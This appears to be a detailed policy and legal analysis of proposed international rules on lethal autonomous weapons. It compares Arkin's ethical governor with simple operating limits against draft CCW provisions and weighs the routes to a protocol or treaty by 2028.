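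The scheme would also need changes to work with rules that allow autonomous weapons. If nobody approves individual strikes, the control station could instead seal the operating limits, the software version and the commander's name before launch. Investigators with independent evidence of where and when an attack happened could later establish whether it was outside those limits. States could try this before a treaty exists. Altmann suggests a trusted intermediary could hold the codes in the meantime and confirm, when asked, that a recording is authentic.

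## Would built-in safeguards satisfy the proposed rules?

No device can satisfy the proposed rules by itself, because most of them impose duties on states and commanders. A safeguard can help meet some of those duties, for example by keeping a weapon inside the area its commander chose. Simple operating limits help more than an ethical governor does, but neither can make the legal assessment that the draft rules assign to a person. If states also banned anti-personnel autonomous weapons, the ban would cover a drone that targets people, no matter how well its governor worked.

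An autonomous weapon with a governor is still autonomous, because a software veto is not human intervention. The governor probably counts as part of the weapon, since the adopted definition, as EJIL: Talk! quotes it, covers components that operate together. Lawyers who review a drone should therefore review its governor too. Under the chair's earlier wording, a manufacturer could have disputed that the governor was part of the weapon, because a drone can fire without one.

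### Seven provisions and two devices

The provisions in the table come mainly from the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, which was stricter than the elements states adopted in September 2026. "Met" means the device does what the provision requires. "Helped" means the device makes compliance easier but leaves much of the work to people or other equipment. "Not met" means it contributes little or nothing. The governor is Arkin's design, and the operating limits are the four bounds an operator sets before launch.

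| Provision | Ethical governor | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|
| People can anticipate and limit the weapon's effects | Helped | Helped |
| A person assesses the legal duties | Not met | Helped |
| Targets, area and time are limited | Helped | Met |
| The weapon cannot change its mission without approval | Helped | Helped |
| The weapon can be deactivated or deactivates itself | Not met | Met |
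| Testers have tried it in realistic conditions | Not met | Helped |
| People remain accountable | Helped | Helped |

A governor makes some effects easier to anticipate. For example, a commander can expect the drone to spare a cemetery on its map. But the governor also makes choices that the commander cannot foresee. In Arkin's convoy demonstration, the software itself calculated where the bomb should land and treated the risk to the people in a taxi as acceptable.

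Operating limits make a weapon's effects more predictable for some targets than for others. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that responds to the signature of a type of military submarine, which a merchant ship is less likely to trigger, with one that targets the utility trucks soldiers use. Fleeing civilians drive similar trucks. The same limits on time and area size could therefore make the first weapon's effects predictable but not the second's.

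The governor already checks the permitted zone and the orders on targets, and a programmer could add a clock and a counter. The governor would then meet the provision on targets, area and time, but only because it contained operating limits. Even those limits depend on recognition software to tell one type of target from another.

Both devices can hold the mission settings fixed, as long as the weapon cannot rewrite them. However, a classifier that kept learning in flight could begin to accept farm trucks as rocket launchers, which would change the permitted target type in practice even though the setting stayed the same. Freezing the software would prevent this. When the governor blocks an attack, Arkin's robot replans and could choose a new route or a different weapon. Under Türkiye's reading of the rule, in the United Nations transcript of 4 September, a new route would probably be allowed,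 but a target outside the orders would not.

A munition that disarms itself after 30 minutes meets the deactivation provision, even if nobody can recall it. In Arkin's design, the governor blocks individual shots but leaves the weapon switched on. The adaptor can disarm the robot completely, but only after it has done more harm than predicted.

Arkin's two scripted simulations are not realistic tests, but better test material now exists. UNODA lists a field manual from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, that describes realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, with legal questions for each. UNIDIR wrote the scenarios for diplomats, but engineers could turn them into test cases and compare a governor's answers with those of military lawyers. This would test the governor's legal reasoning, but not how well the weapon identifies targets.

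Operating limits are easier to test, as the F-16 trials of a virtual fence showed. But the duty to test covers the whole weapon, including the software that recognises targets, so adding a governor means more testing. The governor's rules of engagement can also change before every mission. If each change counted as a significant modification, the December draft would require a legal review before the drone could fly again. If none did, an officer could greatly change what the drone attacks without legal review.

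Arkin's design has an advantage on accountability because the robot cannot use lethal force until someone has explicitly accepted responsibility. But that person may not have chosen the certainty threshold, the list of protected buildings or the table of acceptable harm. Checking a rule base takes longer than the minute a commander needs to check four bounds on a map, and few commanders could tell whether a programmer had left something out.

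### A precaution or a transfer of judgement?

Lawyers on both sides agree that a person must answer for each attack, but they disagree about whether that person may settle the legal questions in advance, through general instructions for software to apply. If this is allowed, a governor is a precaution, much like a fuse that shuts down when it finds no target. Otherwise, an army that relies on a governor is letting a machine make a judgement that humanitarian law reserves for people.

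Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American specialists in the law of war, made the best-known case for permitting autonomous weapons in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They argued that the law does not require a person to take part at the moment of firing, and that people exercise their judgement earlier, when they program the weapon and decide to launch it. They doubted that machines would soon assess military advantage well, but thought that people could set a maximum level of civilian harm for a given kind of target and adjust it as the fighting changed. Arkin's table of necessity levels works in almost the same way.

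Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic had reached the opposite conclusion in *Losing Humanity* (2012), which examined Arkin's governor and found that such a mechanism would not make fully autonomous weapons lawful. They argued that proportionality depends on what a reasonable commander would do in the particular case, and that programmers cannot foresee every case. They called for a treaty to ban the development, production and use of these weapons.

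Schmitt replied in 2013 that this confused weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of a weapon. An army could lawfully use an autonomous weapon that is poor at recognising civilians to attack tanks in a remote desert, where there are no civilians. He was right about the desert, but his answer does very little to support the case for a governor, because an army would want a governor mainly for places where civilians and fighters mix.

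In a December 2025 paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that machines may carry out "certain technical tasks", but says that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. It says that a self-deactivation mechanism, a sensor-based fuse or some future device "does not in and of itself fulfil" the duty to take all feasible precautions. Orders given before an attack are not enough on their own either, because attackers must keep checking the attack and call it off if it becomes unlawful.

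The duty to cancel an attack also gives supporters of governors a good argument for installing one, because a governor keeps checking until the moment of firing, which neither a shell nor a commander without a radio link can do. Whether the commander may count the governor's checks as his own depends partly on when an "attack" begins.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. The Red Cross holds that each strike is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, so the commander must make all the legal assessments by then. It compares this with the Convention's amended mines protocol, where several rules apply from the moment someone lays a mine. On the competing view, an attack begins only when a person or object triggers the weapon to select and strike it. That would make it easier to argue that checks during the weapon's flight are part of planning the attack, though a machine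 would still be making them.

One way to apply the dispute to a particular mission is to ask whether the launch would be lawful with the governor switched off. If a commander sends a drone to find tanks on an empty plain and adds a governor in case a shepherd appears, the launch is lawful anyway and the governor is an extra precaution. If the same drone searches a town for fighters, the launch may be defensible only because the commander expects the governor to stop it from killing other people. In that case, the commander relies on software to decide who is a lawful target.

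Attackers can legitimately rely on equipment. Using a guided bomb in a town, for example, may be lawful only because its guidance works, and lawyers do not say that the pilot has delegated a legal judgement to the guidance system. But the guidance system directs the bomb at a building that a person has already chosen, whereas the governor would have to determine facts on which the legality of the strike depends, such as whether a man lying in a ditch is wounded.

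The commander would also need to know how often the governor fails. Suppose a drone's targeting software proposes 100 attacks, 10 of them unlawful. If the governor blocks eight of those and allows all the lawful ones, the drone carries out 92 attacks, two of them unlawful. The governor prevents most of the unlawful attacks, but the commander was not necessarily entitled to launch the drone just because it had a governor.

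Proportionality depends partly on whether the strikes are part of the same operation. The Red Cross accepts that when weapons attack several radars as part of one operation against an air-defence system, a commander may judge the value of each strike in light of the whole operation. A necessity level set before launch could stay valid throughout such a mission. If the strikes are unconnected, the commander must consider the advantage of each one separately, and a single necessity level for "convoys" is much harder to defend.

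The two sides are closer on the choice of weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that an attacker may have to use something other than an autonomous weapon if that would spare civilians without sacrificing military advantage. The Red Cross makes a similar point about weapons that strike too fast for anyone to intervene or that leave no chance to warn civilians. An army with a working video link therefore could not remove the operator merely because its drone had a governor. The same duty might also oblige a commander who had drones with and without a governor to choose one with it, if trials showed that the governor prevented unlawful strikes with little loss of military advantage.

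*Losing Humanity* was partly a forecast of what machines would be able to do, which better software could prove wrong. The objection to delegating decisions to machines doesn't depend on error rates, so it would apply even to a perfect governor. The objection is weak for flat prohibitions, such as a no-strike zone around a hospital, because a person has made the legal decision and the software only measures a distance. It is much stronger for decisions about surrender, direct participation in hostilities and proportionality.

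### The agreed elements as they stand

The agreed elements would not require a governor or prevent an army from using a weapon equipped with one against people. Because "must" in the text reflects existing law and the practical measures are recommendations, the outcome would depend mostly on how each state interprets its current duties.

Negotiators also removed the traceability requirement, which the ICRC had asked them in August to keep. It was the requirement that a governor was best suited to meet. Arkin's governor can report which rule blocked an attack and which facts it used. It cannot show why the recognition software rated someone as 97 per cent likely to be a combatant, but a weapon with the governor would still have been more traceable than one without it. The adopted text gives armies less reason to pay for this added traceability.

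A government might cite the phrase "control and human judgment" to argue that a governor can supply the control. Human Rights Watch had asked negotiators on 1 September to attach "human" to both words. Greece also preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because, according to a United Nations transcript, "the text clarifies that such control is exercised by humans". Greece's statement is evidence against that argument, but it doesn't bind other states. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control, so it could still treat a governor as one of them.

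### A protocol with the Red Cross bans

Safeguards would not exempt weapons that target people from a protocol containing the Red Cross proposals. The proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons sets no acceptable error rate and makes no exception for weapons with safeguards. A drone that searches for enemy fighters would violate the ban even if a governor stopped every unlawful shot, because the drone would still target people.

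Neither of Arkin's published demonstrations would be lawful under the proposed rules. In the first, the drone looks for a group of soldiers, which the ban forbids. In the second, it attacks a convoy near civilians, but the Red Cross would allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. A governor would add little to the missions that remain, such as hunting radars on an uninhabited island. Its proportionality routine would have no civilian harm to weigh, and most of the restraint would come from a few operating limits.

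Operating limits alone would not be enough either. They can keep a munition inside an area but cannot establish that the area is empty. The Red Cross would also accept self-destruction or self-neutralisation only where effective human supervision is not feasible, and in its position paper it asks for a back-up that deactivates the weapon if the main mechanism fails. The rating for a simple time limit would therefore drop from "met" to "helped".

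The ban would allow a governor that checks human decisions. If an operator picks out a particular group of fighters and orders the strike, the weapon is not autonomous under the agreed definition. A governor could still veto the strike if the group walked into a hospital. All three instruments would allow this use, and the objection to delegation would be much weaker, since the software could only prevent an attack that a person had already judged lawful.

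### The voluntary text the United States prefers

Directive 3000.09 and the draft articles of 2023 are the best guides to a voluntary text that the United States would accept. Operating limits would fit such a text well, because the directive already requires weapons to operate within the time and area their commander intended. A governor's written rules would help meet the requirement that the relevant staff can audit the technology, but Arkin's prototype would fail the requirement for realistic tests against an enemy's countermeasures.

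The directive does not prohibit weapons that target people, so an army could use a governor in such weapons once officials were satisfied with its testing. That would not require settling whether a governor is a precaution or a delegation. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the United States and Russia consider existing law sufficient, but the lawyers disagree about that law.

The table applies the three instruments to four uses. "Depends on existing law" means that the answer under that instrument would depend on how the dispute over delegation is resolved and on the facts of the attack.

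| Use | Agreed elements | Protocol with Red Cross proposals | Voluntary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with a governor that searches for fighters | Depends on existing law | Banned | Depends on existing law, after testing and senior review |
| Drone with a governor that attacks convoys near civilians | Depends on existing law | Banned | Depends on existing law, after testing and senior review |
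| Munition with operating limits that hunts radars in an empty area | Allowed | Allowed, with supervision where feasible | Allowed after testing and senior review |
| Governor that can veto strikes on targets a person has selected | Allowed if the strike is lawful | Allowed if the strike is lawful | Allowed if the strike is lawful |

### Arkin's moratorium and the 2019 roadmap

Arkin has never argued that armies should field his governor as it is. In 2013 he supported the call for a moratorium in Heyns's UN report, so that nobody would deploy such weapons before they met international standards. He opposed a permanent ban because he thought it would lose a chance to save civilians. Heyns's proposed pause was somewhat broader than the one Arkin wanted, because it also covered testing and production. Without tests, nobody could show that a robot had reached Arkin's standard.

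Six years later, Arkin and six other researchers published a roadmap, *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019). The group included Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, two computer scientists who campaign for a ban, and Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09. They looked for measures that all of them could support, without settling their disagreement about a permanent ban.

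Their main proposal was a renewable five-year moratorium on developing, deploying, transferring and using anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It would not have covered weapons aimed at vehicles, or weapons that pursue, within a limited time and area, specific individuals a person has chosen. It would also have exempted research on reducing harm to civilians. The researchers suggested that states might make further exceptions, such as for supervised defences at fixed points.

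The roadmap's technical measures are much simpler than an ethical governor:

- Manufacturers could build geofencing and a hard-wired kill switch into robots that someone might turn into weapons.
- They could put most of the control system into chips that nobody can reprogram.
- Armies should develop communication links that survive interference, so that they can recall their weapons.
- Armies should not jam an opponent's recall signals.
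- Autonomous weapons should not start hostilities without explicit human authorisation.

The first two measures were mainly meant to keep criminals and terrorists from misusing commercial robots. Fixed chips would also make it harder for an army to swap in different software after an inspection. But if the chips contained the recognition software, the army could not update it when the enemy changed its camouflage, so few armies at war would accept chips that held it. A promise not to interfere with recall signals might hold during a tense naval patrol. But in a war like Ukraine's, where jamming is one of the main defences against drones, each side would probably jam the other's frequencies anyway.

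Governments did not adopt the roadmap's proposed moratorium, which would have come up for its first renewal in 2024. It covers much the same weapons as the ban proposed by the Red Cross, so the Red Cross, Arkin and several of his critics have all supported at least a pause on weapons that target people. Good evidence from research could persuade states to let the moratorium lapse, whereas the proposed ban has no end date.

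The Red Cross wording also prohibits development, which could stop work on a governor for such weapons before anyone had tested it properly. Drafters could copy the roadmap's exemption for research, but they would have to decide how much research to allow, because software trained to distinguish surrendering soldiers from fighting ones can also be used to find those who are still fighting.

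## What could follow by 2028, inside the Convention or outside it?

The expert group has until the parties' 2028 meeting to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The parties could then adopt a protocol, settle for a voluntary text or give the group more time. States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the Convention. The United States and Russia could not block that treaty, but they probably would not join it. An extension looks most likely because it requires the least from every government.

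### What each outcome needs

| Outcome | What it needs | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding protocol to the Convention | Consensus on the text and its legal force, then the consent of 20 states before it takes effect | Any party |
| Voluntary text under the Convention | Consensus, including from states that want a treaty | Any party |
| Another extension | Consensus on a new mandate | Any party |
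| Treaty made elsewhere | A majority in the General Assembly, or a government willing to host talks | No single state |

States could adopt a protocol that the United States and Russia never join, as long as neither country objects. Blanchard and Goussac, who interviewed diplomats from every UN regional group in 2025, count declining to break consensus as a form of support. Opponents still have a reason to object, because even a protocol they never join could gradually change what allies and courts expect of them.

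The easiest protocol to agree on would restate existing law. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the group should work out which weapons "can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and which weapons states can only regulate. But a diplomat interviewed in 2025 had already called a ban on "non-existent" weapons unacceptable.

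A voluntary text could be a political declaration or a manual on how humanitarian law applies, like those experts have written for naval and cyber warfare. Some supporters of a treaty would accept a voluntary text because they think any agreed text gives them something to build on, while others fear that reluctant governments would treat it as final.

An extension would suit the United States, which wanted the group to report only in 2031. Some treaty supporters might also prefer to wait, because the next US presidential election is on 7 November 2028 and the US delegation at that year's meeting will probably still represent the current administration.

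### The protocol that failed in 2011

Treaty supporters can also use the consensus rule to block a proposal, as they did in November 2011, when the Convention's Fourth Review Conference considered a protocol on cluster munitions. The 2008 treaty banning most of these weapons was already in force, but China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States had not joined it.

The draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones, some of them only for a transition period. The United States argued that the draft would cover the countries with most of the world's stockpile, and said that its own forces would have to give up more than two million munitions. On the last day, 50 states rejected the text in a joint statement read by Costa Rica. They objected that a new, weaker agreement would restore legitimacy to weapons that the 2008 treaty had outlawed.

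The refusal protected the stronger rule but left the largest stockpiles without any specific limits. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same choice in 2028 if the only protocol on offer restates existing law. They would have less reason to refuse, since there is no stronger treaty for the protocol to undermine. If they first concluded a stronger treaty elsewhere, a later compromise under the Convention would become harder, as it did for cluster munitions.

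### Forcing a conference under Article 8

Article 8 of the Convention allows any party to propose a new protocol by writing to the UN Secretary-General, who must ask all the others whether they want a conference and convene one if a majority agrees. With 128 parties, a majority is 65, as Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains. The campaign recommended this route in August in case the Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations.

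The numbers are close. In August Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, while Automated Decision Research counted 70. But a party that is ready to negotiate might not back a conference that the United States and Russia oppose. The proposal would fall short if two of the 66, or six of the 70, preferred to wait. Some may well prefer to, since France had already said it would accept a lesser mandate.

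Invoking Article 8 would start negotiations, but they might not lead to a protocol. The article requires the conference to adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Blanchard and Goussac trace the consensus rule in the Convention's other meetings to the same article. Supporters could argue that a new conference may choose its own voting rule, but opponents would immediately contest this. The conference would be open to all states, so North Korea, which isn't a party to the Convention, could also object.

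Russia has signalled that it would resist leaving the consensus framework. At the Review Conference, it cited an earlier paper in which it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with defence interests within that framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### A mandate from the General Assembly

The General Assembly can vote to hold a treaty conference and let that conference make decisions by vote. It did this for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017, while one state voted against it. No state with nuclear weapons has joined.

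The Assembly can also adopt a text that a few states have blocked elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later with only those three states voting against.

The Arms Trade Treaty precedent gives both sides a reason to care about the expert group's drafts even if the group never agrees on one. A complete draft in 2028 could go to a vote within weeks, whereas a list of principles would need much more work. The draft would still contain whatever concessions had been made to win over the United States and Russia, so supporters of a treaty would have to decide whether to reopen the text. The comparison is limited because the United States voted for the Arms Trade Treaty but is one of the main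 opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Supporters probably have the votes in the General Assembly. It does not count abstentions, so the 98 states that Stop Killer Robots lists as supporting or open to a binding instrument would be hard to outvote. The obstacle is their reluctance to give up on consensus. Some of the diplomats interviewed in 2025 considered a text that nobody opposed more legitimate than one adopted by majority. Several were wary of repeating the nuclear treaty, which some thought states had drafted in haste. Others said that the consensus rule produces deadlock, which does not make the Convention look legitimate either.

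Another advantage of a process in New York is that it could cover human rights, policing and the risk of escalation, which many states consider outside the Convention's remit.

### A treaty outside the United Nations

States negotiated the landmine and cluster munitions treaties outside the UN after they were disappointed with progress under the Convention. In October 1996, five months after the parties amended the mines protocol, Canada's foreign minister invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban that nobody had yet written. They signed it 14 months later. Norway began similar talks in February 2007, after states at a review conference failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, and states signed that treaty 22 months later.

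If supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons waited for the parties' 2028 meeting to fail and then worked at Norway's pace, they would finish in the second half of 2030. They could start sooner, and Stop Killer Robots thinks one year of negotiations would be enough. But the 2025 interviews suggest that governments will wait. Most of the diplomats saw talks outside the UN as unlikely or undesirable until every UN option had been tried. They also agreed that nobody should choose a new route before the group's mandate ended in 2026. The new mandate gives them the same reason to wait until 2028.

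### How states behaved outside earlier treaties

The United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out of a treaty they could not block. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties are the best evidence of what such a treaty could achieve without them.

Both treaties influenced some states that never joined. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. By the mid-2020s, the Landmine Monitor counted only about a dozen that still made them or kept the option open. Legal trade in the mines nearly stopped. The United States rejected the ban but has not used the mines on any significant scale since 1991.

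Manufacturers in countries outside both treaties felt the effects too. Singapore's ST Engineering announced in 2015 that it no longer made either weapon. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, said in 2016 that it would stop production, citing falling orders and the political difficulty of getting sales approved. Norway's state pension fund had refused to invest in either company because of these weapons, though it is hard to know how much that influenced them.

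The treaties were only part of the reason for American restraint. American commanders also objected to cluster munitions because unexploded bomblets endangered troops advancing over them. Restraint was also easiest while the United States was fighting insurgents and had little use for such weapons. When Ukraine ran short of artillery shells in 2023, the United States sent it cluster munitions, and in November 2024 it approved sending anti-personnel mines. Russia has used both weapons throughout the war.

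A treaty on autonomous weapons could affect exports in a similar way if it covered transfers, which the agreed elements do not. Israel would be affected most. European customers bought more than half of its arms exports in 2024, according to its defence ministry, and European states that joined the treaty could no longer buy any type of weapon it banned. Israeli companies might then decide against developing weapons they could sell only at home, or add a mode in which an operator picks each target.

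Controls on components would achieve less. Unlike a cluster bomblet, the cameras, processors and recognition software in a drone have many civilian uses. Russia's V2U drone contains an Nvidia module despite American export controls, which already cover far more than a treaty on autonomous weapons would.

### Would it bind only those who least need binding?

Austria and Ireland could join a treaty without giving up any weapons. A treaty made up mostly of such states would change little on the battlefield, and it could leave its members at a disadvantage against states that stayed out. Many of the diplomats interviewed in 2025 saw support from the states most likely to use autonomous weapons as essential. Some warned against giving those states too much influence over humanitarian law, partly because they thought those states had a poor record of obeying it.

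Much would depend on countries between these two groups, such as Britain, France, Germany and South Korea, which have advanced arms industries but are not among the firmest opponents of new rules. Blanchard and Goussac note that Britain's decision to support the draft cluster munitions treaty in 2008 helped win over other governments with stockpiles. A treaty with several such members would limit real weapons and close part of the export market.

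Their alliances with the United States would complicate this. A clause in the cluster munitions treaty allows members to fight alongside states that still use the weapons, and these allies would almost certainly want the same clause in a treaty on autonomous weapons. A German brigade could then operate next to an American one whose drones it was not allowed to own. This would weaken the stigma against the weapons, but without such a clause most NATO members would probably not join.

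### The withdrawals from the landmine treaty

Five European members left the landmine treaty within two months: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay, so a threatening neighbour did not make withdrawal inevitable.

Ukraine announced in June 2025 that it would leave the treaty. But under Article 20, a state that is at war when its six-month notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine then told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, though the treaty has no provision for suspension. Article 20 was meant to keep the ban in force when armies are most tempted to break it, but it did not stop Ukraine from setting the ban aside. The Convention has a similar clause, with a year's notice, which would apply to a protocol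 on autonomous weapons.

The withdrawals show that a government may accept a ban in peacetime and drop it when a neighbour that never joined becomes dangerous. More than 150 states remain in the landmine ban, so the withdrawals don't show that it failed. The five states that withdrew are also among those with the most to gain from drones that keep working under jamming, so they might hesitate to join a treaty on autonomous weapons.

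### What has changed the incentives

When the talks began in 2014, a government could support a ban without asking its army to give up much. The war in Ukraine has changed that, mainly because of jamming. In an ordinary arms race, each side wants a weapon because the other might get it, so a treaty can help both. But jamming gives an army a reason to want autonomy whatever weapons the enemy has. Even if Russia gave up autonomous drones, Ukraine would still need drones that work despite Russian jamming.

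This argument is weaker against a narrow ban than against a broad one. Most machine-vision drones in Ukraine follow a target an operator has picked, and none of the main proposals would forbid that. The ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would rule out a drone that searches for soldiers after losing its link. Armies do not yet depend on such drones, but they may by 2028.

Procurement is moving in the same direction. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 was the first with a separate section for autonomy, which totaled $13.4 billion, and the department announced plans to buy hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones by 2027. Much of this money is for uncrewed vehicles and drones that people will steer, so the total is a poor measure of spending on autonomous weapons. But software could later make many of these drones autonomous.

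A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would be easier to accept than the ban on landmines, but also easier to break. States that joined the landmine treaty had to destroy their stockpiles, whereas a state that gave up these weapons could keep its drones and change the program, then change it back in a crisis.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China may have reached an understanding of their own while the Review Conference was meeting. President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved" in any military decision that AI makes and, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched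 without a human being involved".

Read literally, the broader version would require a person to take part whenever a drone chose a target, which is more than the United States has accepted in Geneva. The narrower version would permit nearly every autonomous weapon in service, because an officer who orders an offensive is involved in launching it, even if thousands of drones then pick their own targets.

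Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks records the agreement. China's account, as quoted by the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is even broader and less specific. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put that agreement in writing.

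One of the two governments has announced a result on its own before. After an earlier summit in 2026, China said the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, but the United States had issued no similar statement by the time CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A joint text from that meeting would be much better evidence of an agreement than Bessent's interview.

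Such a text could matter more than anything the expert group writes. Some bans, such as the landmine treaty, began with a minority of committed states, but Blanchard and Goussac point out that major powers have also decided to eliminate a weapon and persuaded others to join them, as with biological and chemical weapons. An agreement on "major military operations" is far from a decision to eliminate a weapon. For now, it helps treaty supporters mainly by letting them quote Bessent's broader version to American diplomats.

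### Expectations and dates to watch

The best available expert judgement comes from interviews in 2025. Many interviewees expected the process to last several more years, and some estimated that a binding treaty would take another decade, until about 2035. They cited geopolitical tension and the consensus rule. These are the impressions of people involved in the talks, some of whom may have had an interest in lowering expectations, but the Review Conference has so far proved them right.

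Some thought that only a clear, high-profile disaster would break the deadlock, as the use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 had helped to do for those weapons. Autonomous weapons are less likely to cause one. In Lebanon, anyone could photograph and count the unexploded bomblets in the fields. But if an autonomous drone killed civilians, the army using it could blame an operator or a malfunction, and the wreckage might not prove otherwise.

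| Date | Event | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | A new UN Secretary-General takes office | Whether Guterres's successor campaigns for a treaty as he did |
| 1–5 March 2027 | Expert group's first session under the new mandate | Whether the first draft restores anything that states cut in September 2026 |
| October–November 2027 | First Committee in New York | Whether the yearly resolution proposes a treaty conference |
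| 10–12 November 2027 | Annual meeting of the Convention's parties | Whether they add meeting days, and whether any state has made an Article 8 proposal |
| 2028 | Expert group's last sessions | Whether the group can agree on a recommendation about legal form |
| 7 November 2028 | US presidential election | Whether the winner would accept binding rules |
| Late 2028 | Parties' meeting | Protocol, voluntary text, extension or no agreement |

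The first draft in 2027 should be an early sign of whether a protocol to the Convention is likely. If it only rewords the September elements, supporters will have less to lose by leaving the Convention, and that autumn's resolution would be their first chance to say so. If it restores the prohibition on weapons with unpredictable effects and the United States does not immediately object, a protocol becomes more plausible than it looked in November 2026.
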